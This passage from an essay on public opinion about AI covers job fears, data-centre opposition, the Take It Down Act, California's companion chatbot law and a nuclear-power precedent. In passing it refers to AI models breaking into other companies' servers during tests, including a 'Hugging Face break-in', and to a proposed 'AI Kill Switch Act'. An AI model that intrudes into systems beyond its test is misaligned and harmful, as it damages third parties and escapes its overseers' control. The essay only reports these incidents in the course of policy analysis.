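Fear of unemployment is a serious alternative because unemployment affects people directly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that in April 2025 Americans expected AI to destroy jobs, but workers did not expect their own to disappear. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that by the following spring, 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The share was 50% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans, a gap that resembles the one in Navigator's figures. The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not show how much the fear grew.

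The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports the same fear in Britain, where 54% of adults were worried about employment, up 13 percentage points from a year earlier, and one in three thought AI could put their job at risk.

Job fears explain the long rise in worry better than the sudden jump in priorities, because nothing suggests that AI began destroying jobs much faster between August and October. These fears may also have made people more receptive to the incidents. A truck driver who already expects AI to take his job, like one the Associated Press interviewed in Minnesota, needs little persuading that the companies are reckless.

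#### Data centres

Some voters who made AI a priority may have been thinking about data centres. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer, the largest change on any AI question in its surveys. Opposition was almost the same among heavy users of AI (60%) and non-users (64%). Demand for regulation hardly changed over those four months, so opposition to data centres does not automatically become support for rules on models. It could still have made AI a higher priority for voters, particularly once data centres became an issue in major races.

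No survey distinguishes between these explanations. A pollster could do so fairly cheaply by asking people who name AI as a priority what they had in mind and whether they had heard of the break-ins. If opinion shifted no more among those who had heard of them than among those who had not, the incidents were probably not the main cause.

### Chatbots, deepfakes and the laws that followed

Harms to individuals have produced laws faster than the break-ins have. Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread widely online in January 2024, and teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for a federal law. The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of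 a valid request.

Lawsuits drew attention to chatbots. Parents sued Character.AI in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 over the deaths of their teenage sons. In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed California's companion chatbot law, which requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take breaks. Even then, he vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he feared it might lead to a complete ban on children using such products.

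The public takes these harms seriously. In Annenberg's summer survey, the share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online exceeded the share expecting a positive one by 50 points. Of the 13 areas in the survey, only privacy and data security did worse, at 63 points. In YouGov's British interviews, 32% of people raised misuse and online harms such as fraud and deepfakes. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on Quinnipiac's September results, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

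These figures show that concern is high, but none compares opinion before and after a particular scandal. So it is unclear whether the lawsuits and deepfakes changed many minds or gave legislators a reason to act on a view that most people already held. Only two members of the House voted against the Take It Down Act.

Both laws mainly regulate how AI is used. They apply to whoever publishes an image, hosts it or runs a companion chatbot, and a developer can train a frontier model without having to consider either law. The objections about innovation and China have little force against them, since nobody believes that restricting fake nude pictures of schoolchildren makes the United States less competitive.

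A model that breaks into another company's servers during a test is harder to deal with in this way, because no customer has misused it. The obvious remedies are rules on how developers build, test and contain their models, and opponents resist those rules most. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) mentions an "AI Kill Switch Act" that members of Congress proposed because of the hacks. But neither that proposal nor any of the three main frontier bills had become law by early December. It is too early to say that the incidents failed to produce a law, since only a few months had passed and the Take It Down Act became law well over a year after the Swift deepfakes.

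### How long such shifts last

The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a useful precedent because it frightened the public without killing anyone at the time. Over several decades, CBS News polled Americans on whether they approved of building more nuclear power plants.

| Year | Approve of building more plants |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 69% |
| 1979, after Three Mile Island | 46% |
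| 1986, after Chernobyl | 34% |
| 2008 | 57% |

Approval of nuclear power fell by 23 points between 1977 and 1979. The Three Mile Island accident may not explain all of the drop, since the polls were two years apart and opposition had already been growing. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had also opened less than two weeks before the accident. But public support rarely falls that far in two years without a dramatic event.

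Four polls across three decades can miss large shifts in opinion. In a 1994 review of nuclear polling, the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap described a sharp drop in support after Three Mile Island, a partial recovery, and then growing opposition in the 1980s. The immediate shock seems to have faded while a slower shift against nuclear power continued. The much worse accident at Chernobyl followed, and majority approval did not return until the 2000s.

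The history of nuclear power suggests that one incident may not be enough to keep opinion changed. Opponents of reactors had local groups, visible plants to protest at and continuing news about rising costs, which kept public attention on the subject between accidents. Data centres may do the same for AI. The comparison is limited because approving of new reactors is closer to approving of faster AI development than to opposing regulation. People could want strict safety rules whether they turned against nuclear power or continued to support it.

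Navigator's two questions could show by spring 2027 whether the shift of 2026 is lasting, because the campaign will be over and the Hugging Face break-in will no longer be recent news. If the share naming AI as a priority falls back towards 11% while about 66% still want more regulation, the autumn's events will have raised attention only temporarily. If both fall, the six-point rise was probably part of the same temporary reaction. If Republicans' views start to shift when no election is near, party loyalty was probably holding them back.
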